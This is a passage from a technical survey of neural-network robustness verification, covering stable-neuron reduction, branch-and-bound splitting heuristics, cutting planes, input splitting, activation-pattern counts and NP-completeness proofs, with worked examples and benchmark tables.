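Always-inactive neurons can simply be removed. Always-active ones are harder to remove, because folding them into the next layer's weights creates connections that skip a layer, and many verifiers don't accept such networks. Zhong and colleagues therefore merge them into n new neurons, where n is the number of neurons in the next layer. Each new neuron carries the combined contribution of the always-active neurons to one neuron in the next layer.

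When neurons are merged, their combined contribution can be negative, and the ReLU would then set it to zero. In one example on the square −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1, a merged neuron has the preactivation x1 − x2 + 1, which falls to −1 at (−1, 1). Raising the constant from 1 to 2 keeps the neuron active on the whole square, and the next layer subtracts the extra 1.

The reduction starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. The output layer often has only ten neurons, so the reduction can replace hundreds of always-active neurons in the last hidden layer with ten. That layer is then small as well, which helps reduce the layer before it.

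Zhong and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers on about 30 robustness problems each, leaving out problems with known counterexamples. The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average and 95 times fewer in the best case. The table shows four of the networks and α,β-CROWN's average time on each, counting only the problems it finished both with and without the reduction.

| Network | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Time before | Time after |
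|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 13.5 s | 11.8 s |
| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

Over all 12 networks, α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times faster on average and proved 11 more properties within its 300-second limit. VeriNet, another exact verifier, ran 1.65 times faster on average, and PRIMA, a bounded verifier that relaxes neurons jointly, ran 1.99 times faster.

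The speed-ups are much smaller than the reductions in size because every possibly unstable neuron remains. With the same bounds, an integer program for the reduced network would have as many binary variables as one for the original. Zhong and colleagues also convert convolutional layers to fully connected ones, which can take longer to compute.

The reduction is valid for only one ball, so a verifier must repeat it for each image. Detecting stable neurons with CROWN took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds. α-CROWN found few additional stable neurons. On the large MNIST network, it reduced the count from 3,251 to 3,230 but took 5 seconds instead of 0.3. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) also removes the inactive neurons that α-CROWN finds, and notes that finding all inactive neurons would be almost equivalent to solving the original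 verification problem.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and changes the network by shifting the biases of neurons that are active on very few sampled inputs, for example at most 1%. These neurons become always inactive and can also be removed. As with ReLU pruning, a proof for the changed network may not hold for the original.

### Binary variables for only some unstable neurons

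A verifier can also give binary variables to a few unstable neurons and relax the others. The resulting bound is still sound, and with K binary variables the solver needs at most 2^K linear programs, one for each combination of phases. Liao and colleagues call this partial MILP (mixed-integer linear program).

Choosing which neurons to give binary variables is difficult because a binary variable for one neuron may not tighten the bound unless another neuron has one too. In the small network, relaxing both z1 and z2 gives an upper bound of 1.5 on w_2.5. A binary variable for z1 alone does not lower this bound. At (1, 1), a1 is exactly 2, but z2 is 0 and its relaxation still allows a2 = 1, so w_2.5 can be 2 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. A binary variable for z2 alone also leaves the bound at 1.5, which is reached at (1, −1). Using binary variables for both neurons lowers the bound to 0.5.

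Liao and colleagues first solve the fully relaxed program and measure how far each neuron's output in the solution is from its true ReLU value. They then score each neuron by estimating how much correcting its output would improve the bound. The score is never lower than the true gain from adding that one binary variable, so a neuron with a score of zero is not worth adding by itself. A positive score does not guarantee a gain. For example, if the solver returns the point (1, 1) above, z2 gets a score of 1 although adding it alone gains nothing.

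On one CIFAR-10 image, 4 neurons chosen by this score tightened the fourth-layer bounds as much as 24 neurons chosen by an older rule, which multiplies the width of a neuron's interval by the size of its outgoing weight.

Two unstable neurons can sometimes share a binary variable. If their preactivations are z and −z, one is active exactly when the other is inactive, so one variable describes both. *SART* (2026) argues more generally that unstable neurons and binary variables need not correspond one to one.

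### Integer programming and specialized verifiers

On difficult networks, solving a full integer program is now much slower than using the leading specialized verifiers. Liao and colleagues compared several methods on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.026. Attacks had already shown that at most 90 of the 100 test images could be robust.

| Method | Time limit per image | Proved robust | Average time |
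|---|---|---|---|
| Full integer program | 10,000 s | 40 | 6,100 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 s | 40 | 1,026 s |
| α,β-CROWN for 10 s, then partial MILP | – | 77 | 46 s |

Solving the full mixed-integer program proved no more images robust than α,β-CROWN did, and took about six times as long. But solving many small integer programs to tighten the bounds layer by layer nearly doubled the number of images proved robust, and took far less time than either method.

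The combination also helped on a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs. It left 11% of the images undecided, compared with 20% for α,β-CROWN alone with a limit of 2,000 seconds, and the average times were similar. On a residual network trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds on average, leaving none for integer programming.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Some of these tools still use integer programming. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses it for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN. Vibecheck, which came second, includes it among several methods, and Bright, which came seventh, can pass subproblems to an integer-programming solver.

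Specialized verifiers gain much of their speed from parallel hardware. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, α,β-CROWN ran on more than 4,096 GPU threads, while partial MILP used 20 CPU threads. General solvers have also become faster. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s from better algorithms and hardware combined. They also note that linear-programming solvers are starting to use GPUs effectively.

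## Branch and bound: splitting on unstable neurons

Like integer-programming solvers, specialized verifiers use a case-by-case search called branch and bound, but they fix the phases of neurons directly. They usually bound each case by back-substitution instead of solving a linear program, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open cases. Each case consists of the ball and a set of neurons with fixed phases. At the start there is one case, with no fixed phases. The verifier then repeats these steps:

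1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over the inputs that belong to it.
2. If the bound is positive, close the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network at a promising point, such as the one where the linear bound is lowest. If the true margin there is negative, stop, because this point is a counterexample.
4. If it is not, choose a possibly unstable neuron with preactivation z and add two cases to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

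If the list becomes empty, the network is robust, because every input in the ball belongs to a closed case. The cases form a tree, with the original problem at the root and two branches below each split.

The search always ends, because each split fixes the phase of one possibly unstable neuron, and U such neurons have at most 2^U combinations of phases. Once a case has no possibly unstable neurons left, the network is affine there and a linear program gives the exact minimum of the margin. If that minimum is negative, the program's solution is a counterexample.

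Most tools run an attack before branching. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) reports that on four image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's attack found every counterexample that the tool reported, so all its later successes were proofs of robustness. A proof has to close every branch. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order in which the verifier takes the branches therefore doesn't affect the total time, as long as the branches share no information. The total time does depend heavily on which neurons the verifier splits.

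### What a split changes

Each case needs only one phase of the split neuron, so that neuron's relaxation error disappears.

The split also restricts the inputs, which can make other neurons stable. Suppose the small network had another first-layer neuron, z5 = x1 + x2 + 0.5, which is unstable on the square of radius 1. Since z5 = z1 + 0.5, it is at least 0.5 in the case z1 ≥ 0, so it is always active there. In the other case it ranges from −1.5 to 0.5 and is still unstable.

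Back-substitution alone ignores the restriction, because its last step minimizes over the whole ball. A multiplier β ≥ 0 can account for it. If L is a lower bound on some quantity and the case requires z ≥ 0, then L − βz is also a valid lower bound in that case, because βz is non-negative. The verifier tunes β by gradient ascent, along with the slopes α, and the tool α,β-CROWN is named after these two parameters. In the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, for example, w_2.5 = x1 − 0.5, which has a minimum of −1.5 on the square. Subtracting z1/2 and z2/2 cancels x1 and leaves −0.5, the true minimum in that case.

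Tuning β for every hidden neuron at every node would take too long. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations therefore compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the root, and then tune only the output bound. As a result, the verifier may keep relaxing a neuron that earlier splits have already made stable.

A split sometimes lowers the bound in α,β-CROWN, which searches for good slopes separately in each case. This cannot happen with a full linear program, because a split only adds constraints. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, compared each node of α,β-CROWN's search trees with its parent. The bound stayed the same or rose in 96.6% of the pairs on one MNIST network and in at least 99.7% on four other networks.

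### The small network in seven nodes

At the root, the lower bound on m is −0.75, and three neurons that affect m are possibly unstable: z1, z2 and w_2.5. Suppose the verifier splits z1.

If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 = x1 + x2, so w_2.5 = x2 + a2 − 0.5. The range of z2 is still −2 to 2, and its upper line gives w_2.5 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.5. This reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), so the bound on m is still −0.75. If z1 ≤ 0, then w_2.5 ≤ 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (−1, −1), so the bound is again −0.75.

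The verifier next splits z2 in both cases.

| Case | w_2.5 | Largest value | Bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x2 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | −x2 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | −x1 − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The verifier closes all four cases, which proves the network robust after 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. In each case w_2.5 is still unstable, ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. The verifier doesn't have to split it because the bound on m depends only on the largest output of w_2.5, and the upper line of the relaxation is exact at the top of a neuron's range.

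Splitting on w_2.5 first would have been worse. The case w_2.5 ≤ 0 closes immediately with m = 0.75, but the case w_2.5 ≥ 0 still has the bound −0.75 and needs the same splits on z1 and z2 as before, for a total of nine nodes. On a large network, a useless split near the root can double the work below it.

### Choosing the neuron to split

A widely used rule called BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound from quantities the verifier has already computed. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the usual rule in α,β-CROWN, takes the neurons with the best BaBSR scores, computes bounds for both cases of each, and picks the neuron with the best result.

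*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* instead looks at the point where the bound failed. In an L_∞ ball, the linear lower bound on the margin is lowest at a corner x*, which the signs of its coefficients determine. If the true margin at x* is not negative, relaxation error must be responsible for the negative bound. The score of a neuron is

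|A| × (upper line at x* − true ReLU output at x*)

where A is the coefficient of the neuron's output in back-substitution. Only neurons with negative A get a score, because for these the bound uses the upper line, which tuning the slopes cannot move.

The neuron with the narrower range can be the better one to split. Suppose two neurons both have A = −1. The first has bounds −2 and 18 and a preactivation of 8 at x*. Its upper line, 0.9z + 1.8, is 9 at z = 8, for an error of 1. The second has bounds −4 and 4 and a preactivation of 0 at x*. Its upper line, 0.5z + 2, is 2 at z = 0, for an error of 2. The second neuron is the better choice because its error is larger.

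In the small network, the linear bound at the root is constant, so any corner can serve as x*. At (−1, −1), z1 is −2, where its upper line is exact, and z2 is 0, where its upper line has the largest error. The rule therefore gives z2 as the first split, then z1 in both resulting cases. The proof takes seven nodes.

The table compares the three rules inside α,β-CROWN. It gives the mean number of branches, the median in brackets, and the mean time.

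| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

A few hard problems account for most of the branches. On the wide network, the counterexample-guided rule needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, yet its mean branch count was much higher. FSB had the lowest mean on every network because it tries out candidate splits before choosing one. These trials take time, and on the deep network FSB was the slowest of the three rules.

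The original score, which ignores the error of the lower line, needed 578 branches on average on the base network. A variant that also counted this error needed 43,855 on the same problems.

Davis and colleagues extend the idea behind FSB by looking two splits ahead. For each of 15 candidates, their version of α,β-CROWN simulates the split and a further split in each of the two resulting cases, then scores the results. The score favors balanced splits, because a lopsided split leaves one case almost as hard as the original problem. If the two cases of a split make progress a and b, the formula is ab/(a + b + 1), so progress of 5 and 5 scores about 2.3, while 9 and 1 scores about 0.8.

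Looking two splits ahead helps in the small network. Splitting on z1 or z2 alone appears useless, while splitting on w_2.5 closes one case, but splitting on both z1 and z2 closes every case.

Because the simulations are slow, Davis and colleagues use them only in the first five rounds, where a bad choice matters most, and then switch to FSB. On the problems that needed branching, this made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, but it solved only two more problems in total. In Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs, progress is the number of other neurons that a split makes stable. Lookahead raised the number of problems Marabou solved from 30 to 47 on one benchmark, but made little difference on most MNIST networks. It cut the time for one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds, but increased the time for an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

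A verifier can also save time by skipping nodes. In the small network, the two nodes after the first split contributed nothing, and splitting z1 and z2 together would have avoided bounding them. Ren and colleagues generalize this with a verifier that jumps ahead by an exponentially growing number of splits until a case closes, since the bound nearly always rises along a path. It then searches backwards for the shallowest case on that path that closes, because a shallower case covers more of the ball. A refined version uses how fast the bound rises to predict where cases will start to close. Across five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, skipping nodes cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

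### Fixing more phases at each node

Once a verifier proves a neuron stable at a node, it never has to split that neuron below the node. VeriStable, Duong and colleagues' extension of the earlier verifier NeuralSAT, looks for such neurons during the search. At selected nodes, it builds an integer program that includes the phases fixed so far and uses it to tighten the bounds of up to 64 neurons. It prioritizes neurons with a bound close to zero, and for each neuron it tightens the bound nearer to zero first, because a small improvement may be enough to fix the phase. If the solver does not finish, the search continues with the old bounds.

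Duong and colleagues tested stabilization on 51 hard MNIST problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. NeuralSAT solved 4 problems without stabilization or parallel search, which explores many branches at once. It solved 6 with stabilization alone, 14 with parallel search alone, and 38 with both. Stabilization makes the tree narrower, so the parallel search can cover a larger share of it. Restarting the search with different splits whenever the tree grew too large brought the total to 48. NeuralSAT fixed most neurons early in the search, when fixing a neuron saves the most work.

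Lookahead can also fix phases. If a neuron has a non-negative lower bound in both cases of a simulated split, it is always active, since every input belongs to one of the two cases. This holds even when tightening one neuron's bounds loosens another's, because a looser bound is still valid. Davis and colleagues use this inference in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they consider it unsound because of such loosening. Davis and Wu later proved that combining the bounds from the two cases is sound whenever the bounds themselves are, and used it in both tools.

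### Cuts and conflicts from closed branches

A closed case also gives information about the rest of the tree. Let p_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive, as in the integer encoding. Suppose the verifier closes the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. No counterexample can then have that combination of phases, so every counterexample satisfies

p1 + p3 ≥ 1

An inequality like this is called a cutting plane, or cut. It can tighten the relaxation in other cases without excluding any counterexample. In those relaxations, p_i may take any value between 0 and 1 if neuron i has no fixed phase. If a closed case fixes k neurons as active, its cut requires the sum of p_i over those neurons, minus the sum over the neurons fixed as inactive, to be at most k − 1.

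Earlier verifiers obtained cuts from integer-programming solvers, which are too slow for large networks. BICCOS, a method by Zhou and colleagues, derives them from closed branches instead. These cuts are useless in their original form because every other branch of the same tree already satisfies them. For example, where neuron 1 is active, p1 = 1 and the inequality holds whether or not neuron 3 is active.

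The cuts become useful when the verifier can shorten them. BICCOS drops the splits that contributed least to the bound and recomputes the bound without them. If the case with only neuron 3 inactive also closes, the cut becomes p3 ≥ 1. Neuron 3 must then be active in every counterexample, so the verifier can fix its phase throughout the tree. Shortening can fail, as it does in the small network, where each of the four closed cases needs both of its splits and dropping either one returns the bound to −0.75.

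BICCOS searches the tree level by level, closing cases with few splits first, so that it finds cuts involving few neurons early. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees that split on different neurons, since a cut from one tree can help in another even if it isn't shortened. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS raised the share of images proved robust from 47.5% to 54.5%. Attacks had shown that at most 65% could be robust.

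Davis and Wu have the verifier gather extra information before it starts to branch. It fixes each possibly unstable neuron to one phase and then the other, and runs a quick bound calculation each time. If the bounds rule out a counterexample in one phase, the neuron must have the opposite phase in every counterexample. If fixing the phase makes another neuron stable, this gives an implication, such as "if neuron 5 is active, neuron 8 is inactive". At each node, a SAT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold together, combines these facts. It can fix further phases, close the node if its phases contradict each other, or shorten a cut by removing phases that follow from the others.

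The table gives the average number of cases that α,β-CROWN visited.

| Network | BICCOS | BICCOS with implications |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 2,447 | 1,583 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 4,434 | 2,713 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 9,096 | 2,652 |
| TinyImageNet | 1,684 | 1,763 |

The search shrank by 35% to 71% on the CIFAR-10 networks but grew slightly on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Using the implications also led to one to four more proofs on each network. The additional problems solved were presumably hard, which may have raised the averages.

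Closed branches can also help with later problems on the same network. To find the largest radius at which an image is robust, one usually runs a verifier many times at different radii. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the combinations of phases that earlier runs ruled out, which they call conflicts. A conflict remains valid if the new problem only restricts the old one, for instance by using a smaller ball. In the small network, no counterexample on the square of radius 1 has z1 and z2 both active, so none does at radius 0.5 either. At radius 1.3 this no longer holds, because the point (1.3, 0) is a counterexample with both neurons active and m = −0.05.

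On an MNIST network, reusing conflicts reduced the average time to find an image's robust radius from 316 to 234 seconds. Each search recorded about 107 conflicts, but they closed a case or fixed a phase only about eight times. The gain therefore came from a few conflicts, perhaps because each removed a large part of the tree.

### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also split the input ball instead of a neuron, usually by halving the range of one input. This narrows the ranges of many neurons at once, and each half is a smaller box that ordinary back-substitution can handle without multipliers.

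However, splitting the input does not fix the phase of any particular neuron. The inputs with z1 = 0 lie on the diagonal x1 = −x2, while an input split cuts the square parallel to one of its sides. Any box that the diagonal passes through contains inputs on both sides of it, so z1 is still unstable there and becomes stable only in boxes that lie entirely on one side.

In the small network, cutting the square at x1 = 0 raises the bound on m from −0.75 to about −0.42 in both halves, whereas splitting z1 did not raise it. Cutting the halves at x2 = 0 gives four smaller squares. In each, exactly one of z1 and z2 is stable, and the bound is −0.25. If the verifier keeps halving the longer side, it needs 31 nodes for the proof, compared with 7 when it splits neurons.

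Input splitting works best with few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard set for aircraft collision avoidance, have five inputs and 300 neurons each, so halving every input once gives only 32 boxes. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, it would give 2^784 boxes. Halving just one pixel's range helps very little. For a first-layer neuron that weights all pixels equally, it shrinks the neuron's range by 0.06%. Verifiers therefore split on neurons rather than inputs when the inputs are images.

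Verifiers can combine neuron splitting with input splitting. Elsaleh and colleagues also tested problems from a spacecraft docking controller with four inputs. Their verifier splits neurons until it reaches a time limit, then halves the input region and tries again on each half. Every conflict found on the whole region also holds on each half, and reusing these conflicts cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

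### Shrinking the region with linear constraints

*Clip-and-Verify* reuses the linear bounds from back-substitution. If a case requires z ≥ 0, the linear upper bound on z must also be non-negative, which gives a linear constraint on the input. The linear lower bound on the margin gives a second constraint, because the verifier has already proved robustness wherever that bound is positive and only needs to consider the remaining inputs.

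Take the quarter of the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Back-substitution gives

m ≥ 5/12 − (x1 + x2)/3

This is positive wherever x1 + x2 < 1.25, so a counterexample would need x1 + x2 ≥ 1.25. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.25. The verifier can therefore shrink the box to 0.25 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1, and the bound on m rises from −0.25 to −0.125 without a split.

Relaxed clipping computes each new side of the box with a simple formula. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons on the smaller box. For one network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while computing the bounds from scratch took 10 seconds. Complete clipping bounds selected hidden neurons directly under the constraints, which gives tighter results but takes longer.

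The table shows the total number of cases and the total time for three benchmarks with input splitting.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (control systems) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

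Complete clipping always gave the smallest tree, with up to 96% fewer cases, but it was the fastest only on lsnc. On nn4sys, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time. On a harder problem, a controller for a small drone, the verifier without clipping had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and needed 2.6 billion cases, while complete clipping took 22 hours and needed 1.1 billion.

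### How large a network branch and bound can handle

α,β-CROWN, which now includes both BICCOS and clipping, won the annual verification competition in 2024 and 2025. Among the large image classifiers in the 2024 competition were networks for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet. They have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. *Clip-and-Verify* reports how many of the 200 problems in each set α,β-CROWN could prove with different methods.

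| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron splitting alone | 119 | 135 |
| With BICCOS | 121 | 138 |
| With BICCOS and clipping | 131 | 144 |
| No counterexample found | 168 | 157 |

Most tools did much worse on these networks. In the 2024 competition, the verifier PyRAT proved 68 and 49 of the problems, and Marabou proved none.

A larger network is not always harder to verify. BICCOS left 10.5% of images undecided on CNN-B-Adv and 6.5% on the much larger TinyImageNet network.

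## How many activation patterns there are, and how hard the problem is in theory

With U possibly unstable neurons there are 2^U combinations of phases, and people often quote this number as the difficulty of exact verification. It is only an upper limit. Some combinations may belong to no input in the ball, and a search can often close a case that still contains several patterns. Three numbers are therefore easy to confuse:

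- the patterns that the computed bounds allow, 2^U
- the patterns that occur somewhere in the ball
- the cases that a search visits before it finishes

### The three numbers in the small network

Without bounds, the small network's eight neurons allow 2^8 = 256 activation patterns. On the square of radius 1, z3 and z4 are stable and z1 and z2 are unstable. The number of possibly unstable neurons in the second layer depends on the bounding method.

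| Bounds | U | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 256 |
| Intervals | 2 + 4 = 6 | 64 |
| Back-substitution, slopes 0 or 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 32 |
| Tuned slopes or linear programs | 2 + 2 = 4 | 16 |
| Integer programs | 2 + 1 = 3 | 8 |

All eight patterns in the last row occur. The two diagonals, where z1 = 0 and z2 = 0, cut the square into four triangles. In each triangle, w_2.5 = max(|x1|, |x2|) − 0.5 is negative near the centre and positive near the edge, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 patterns.

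Branch and bound needed only four closed cases, seven nodes in total, because it never had to split w_2.5. A search can also visit more cases than there are patterns. Halving the input ranges instead of fixing phases took 31 nodes on the same problem.

Even exact bounds can allow patterns that never occur. With the extra neuron z5 = z1 + 0.5 from the section on branch and bound, U rises to 4 and the bounds allow 16 patterns. Only 12 of them occur, because z5 cannot be negative where z1 is positive.

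### Few inputs allow few patterns

The number of inputs, d, also limits the number of patterns. Each unstable neuron in the first layer has a hyperplane z = 0 that passes through the ball, and the pattern changes only where the input crosses one. So the question is how many regions U hyperplanes can make. (This leaves aside patterns that occur only where some preactivation is exactly zero.)

Let r(U, d) be the largest possible number, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one is itself a space of dimension d − 1, and the U − 1 earlier hyperplanes cut it into at most r(U − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece divides one existing region in two. Hence

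r(U, d) = r(U − 1, d) + r(U − 1, d − 1)

with r(0, d) = r(U, 0) = 1, and the solution is a sum of binomial coefficients:

r(U, d) = C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. The tenth line crosses at most nine others, which cut it into at most ten pieces, so it adds at most ten regions. Ten unstable neurons therefore have at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 patterns, and the formula gives the same number, 1 + 10 + 45. If every combination of phases were possible, there would be 1,024 patterns.

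For a fixed d, the sum grows like U^d instead of 2^U. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, 50 unstable neurons in the first layer have at most about 2.4 million patterns, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15. If d is at least U, however, the sum equals 2^U. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for them the formula gives a bound below 2^U only when a layer has more than 784 unstable neurons.

The formula fails for deeper neurons because the points where their preactivation is zero do not form a hyperplane. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, but the three unstable neurons of the small network produce eight. The points with w_2.5 = 0 form a smaller square around the centre, and this square crosses each diagonal twice.

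Counting layer by layer still gives an upper bound on the number of regions. Within a region where all earlier phases are fixed, the next layer's preactivations are affine in the input, so its n neurons cut the region into at most about n^d parts. A network with ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n neurons each therefore has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions.

### Typical networks have far fewer patterns than the maximum

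These are worst cases. Some specially constructed networks have a number of regions that grows exponentially with depth, and Hanin and Rolnick asked whether ordinary networks come anywhere near this. For a network with random weights and biases, N neurons and d ≤ N inputs, they proved that the average number of activation regions in a cube is at most

(T N)^d / d!

per unit of volume. Depth does not appear in the formula, so one deep network and one shallow network with the same N and T get the same limit.

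The theorem assumes that weights are not tied, which rules out convolutional layers. The biases must have a bounded probability density even when the other parameters are known, and the gradients of the neurons must not be too large on average. The constant T depends on the bounds on the density and the gradients. The cube must also be larger than a certain minimum size. Training can break these conditions, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick found that the count stayed close to the same scale during training, even when the network had to memorize its data.

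This result does not limit a verifier's work on a given image, because it concerns an average over random networks, while the verifier checks one trained network on a ball that may be smaller than the minimum cube. The limit is also very large for images. With T = 1, 5,000 neurons and 784 inputs, it is about 10^969, which is far below 2^5000 ≈ 10^1505 but still too many patterns to enumerate.

Regions are not spread evenly, and the ones near data points matter most for verification. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, estimated the density of regions by placing a few points around an example and counting the neurons that change sign among them. Late in training, the regions moved away from the training examples and towards the boundary between classes. This is encouraging for verification, since the inputs being verified usually resemble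 the training data. But a count based on a few points can miss unstable neurons, so it gives no upper limit on the number of patterns in a ball.

### Why 2^U linear programs are enough

As in branch and bound, once a verifier has fixed the phases of all U possibly unstable neurons, one linear program gives the minimum of the margin over the inputs with those phases. The verifier can therefore settle any robustness question by brute force: it solves all 2^U linear programs and takes the smallest answer. (The L_2 ball adds a quadratic constraint, so there each problem is convex but no longer linear.)

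With interval bounds, the small network would need 64 linear programs. Of these, 56 have no solution because no input has the required phases, and the other eight give a minimum of 0.25.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use the same step to show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. A stable ReLU needs no choice of phase, so the argument also works when only U is bounded. The total time is at most 2^U times a polynomial in the problem size N. Exact verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in U, which means that some algorithm solves it in time f(U) · N^c, where c does not depend on U.

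A network with a million stable neurons and ten unstable ones is easy in principle, because each wrong class needs only 1,024 linear programs. But the guarantee is of little use with even a few dozen unstable neurons. At a millisecond per program, 30 would take 12 days per wrong class and 40 would take 35 years. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST classifier had about 121 possibly unstable neurons per image, yet the solver usually finished without branching. It was this fast because the bounds were tight, which is a separate reason from the fixed-parameter guarantee.

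### Finding a counterexample is NP-complete

The exponential factor is probably unavoidable in some form, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that one can check a suitable certificate for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, and that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP). Deciding whether a network is robust is the complementary problem, and is coNP-complete.

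Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of it. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate. Its coordinates are real numbers, and the proof did not show that they can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases of the neurons, which take one bit per ReLU. A single linear program then checks whether a counterexample with those phases exists.

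The other half translates 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem has n variables that can be true or false and m clauses, such as "X1 or not X2 or X3", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, let

s = x1 + (1 − x2) + x3

The clause's output is min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s). When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, so the outputs add up to m if and only if the assignment satisfies the formula.

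But the inputs may also be fractions. If every input is 1/2, every clause has s = 1.5 and counts as true, even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues added a component that was supposed to exclude such inputs, but it let some of them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

|x − 1/2| − 1/2 = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later published a different repair.

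### One neuron can be as hard as the whole network

A variation on this construction shows that it can be just as hard to decide whether a single neuron is stable. Take a second-layer neuron with the preactivation

v = (sum of the clause outputs) − m + 1/2 + 3 · (sum over all inputs of |x_i − 1/2| − 1/2)

The inputs range over the L_∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point (1/2, …, 1/2). Any assignment that satisfies the formula gives v = 1/2.

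Suppose instead that no assignment does. Take any input in the ball and round each coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Let D be the total distance the coordinates move. The rounded point makes at least one clause false, so before rounding that clause's output was at most 3D. Every other clause output is at most 1, and the last term of v is exactly −3D. Therefore

v ≤ (m − 1) + 3D − m + 1/2 − 3D = −1/2

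Since v is also negative at the centre of the ball, the neuron is unstable if the formula has a solution and always inactive if it has none. A polynomial-time algorithm that classified every second-layer neuron correctly could therefore also be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Classifying a first-layer neuron, by contrast, requires computing only one norm.

The problem stays hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove it for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, if the network may be deep. Their input regions are convex sets, such as the box formed by an L_∞ ball.

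### What a cost of 2^U applies to

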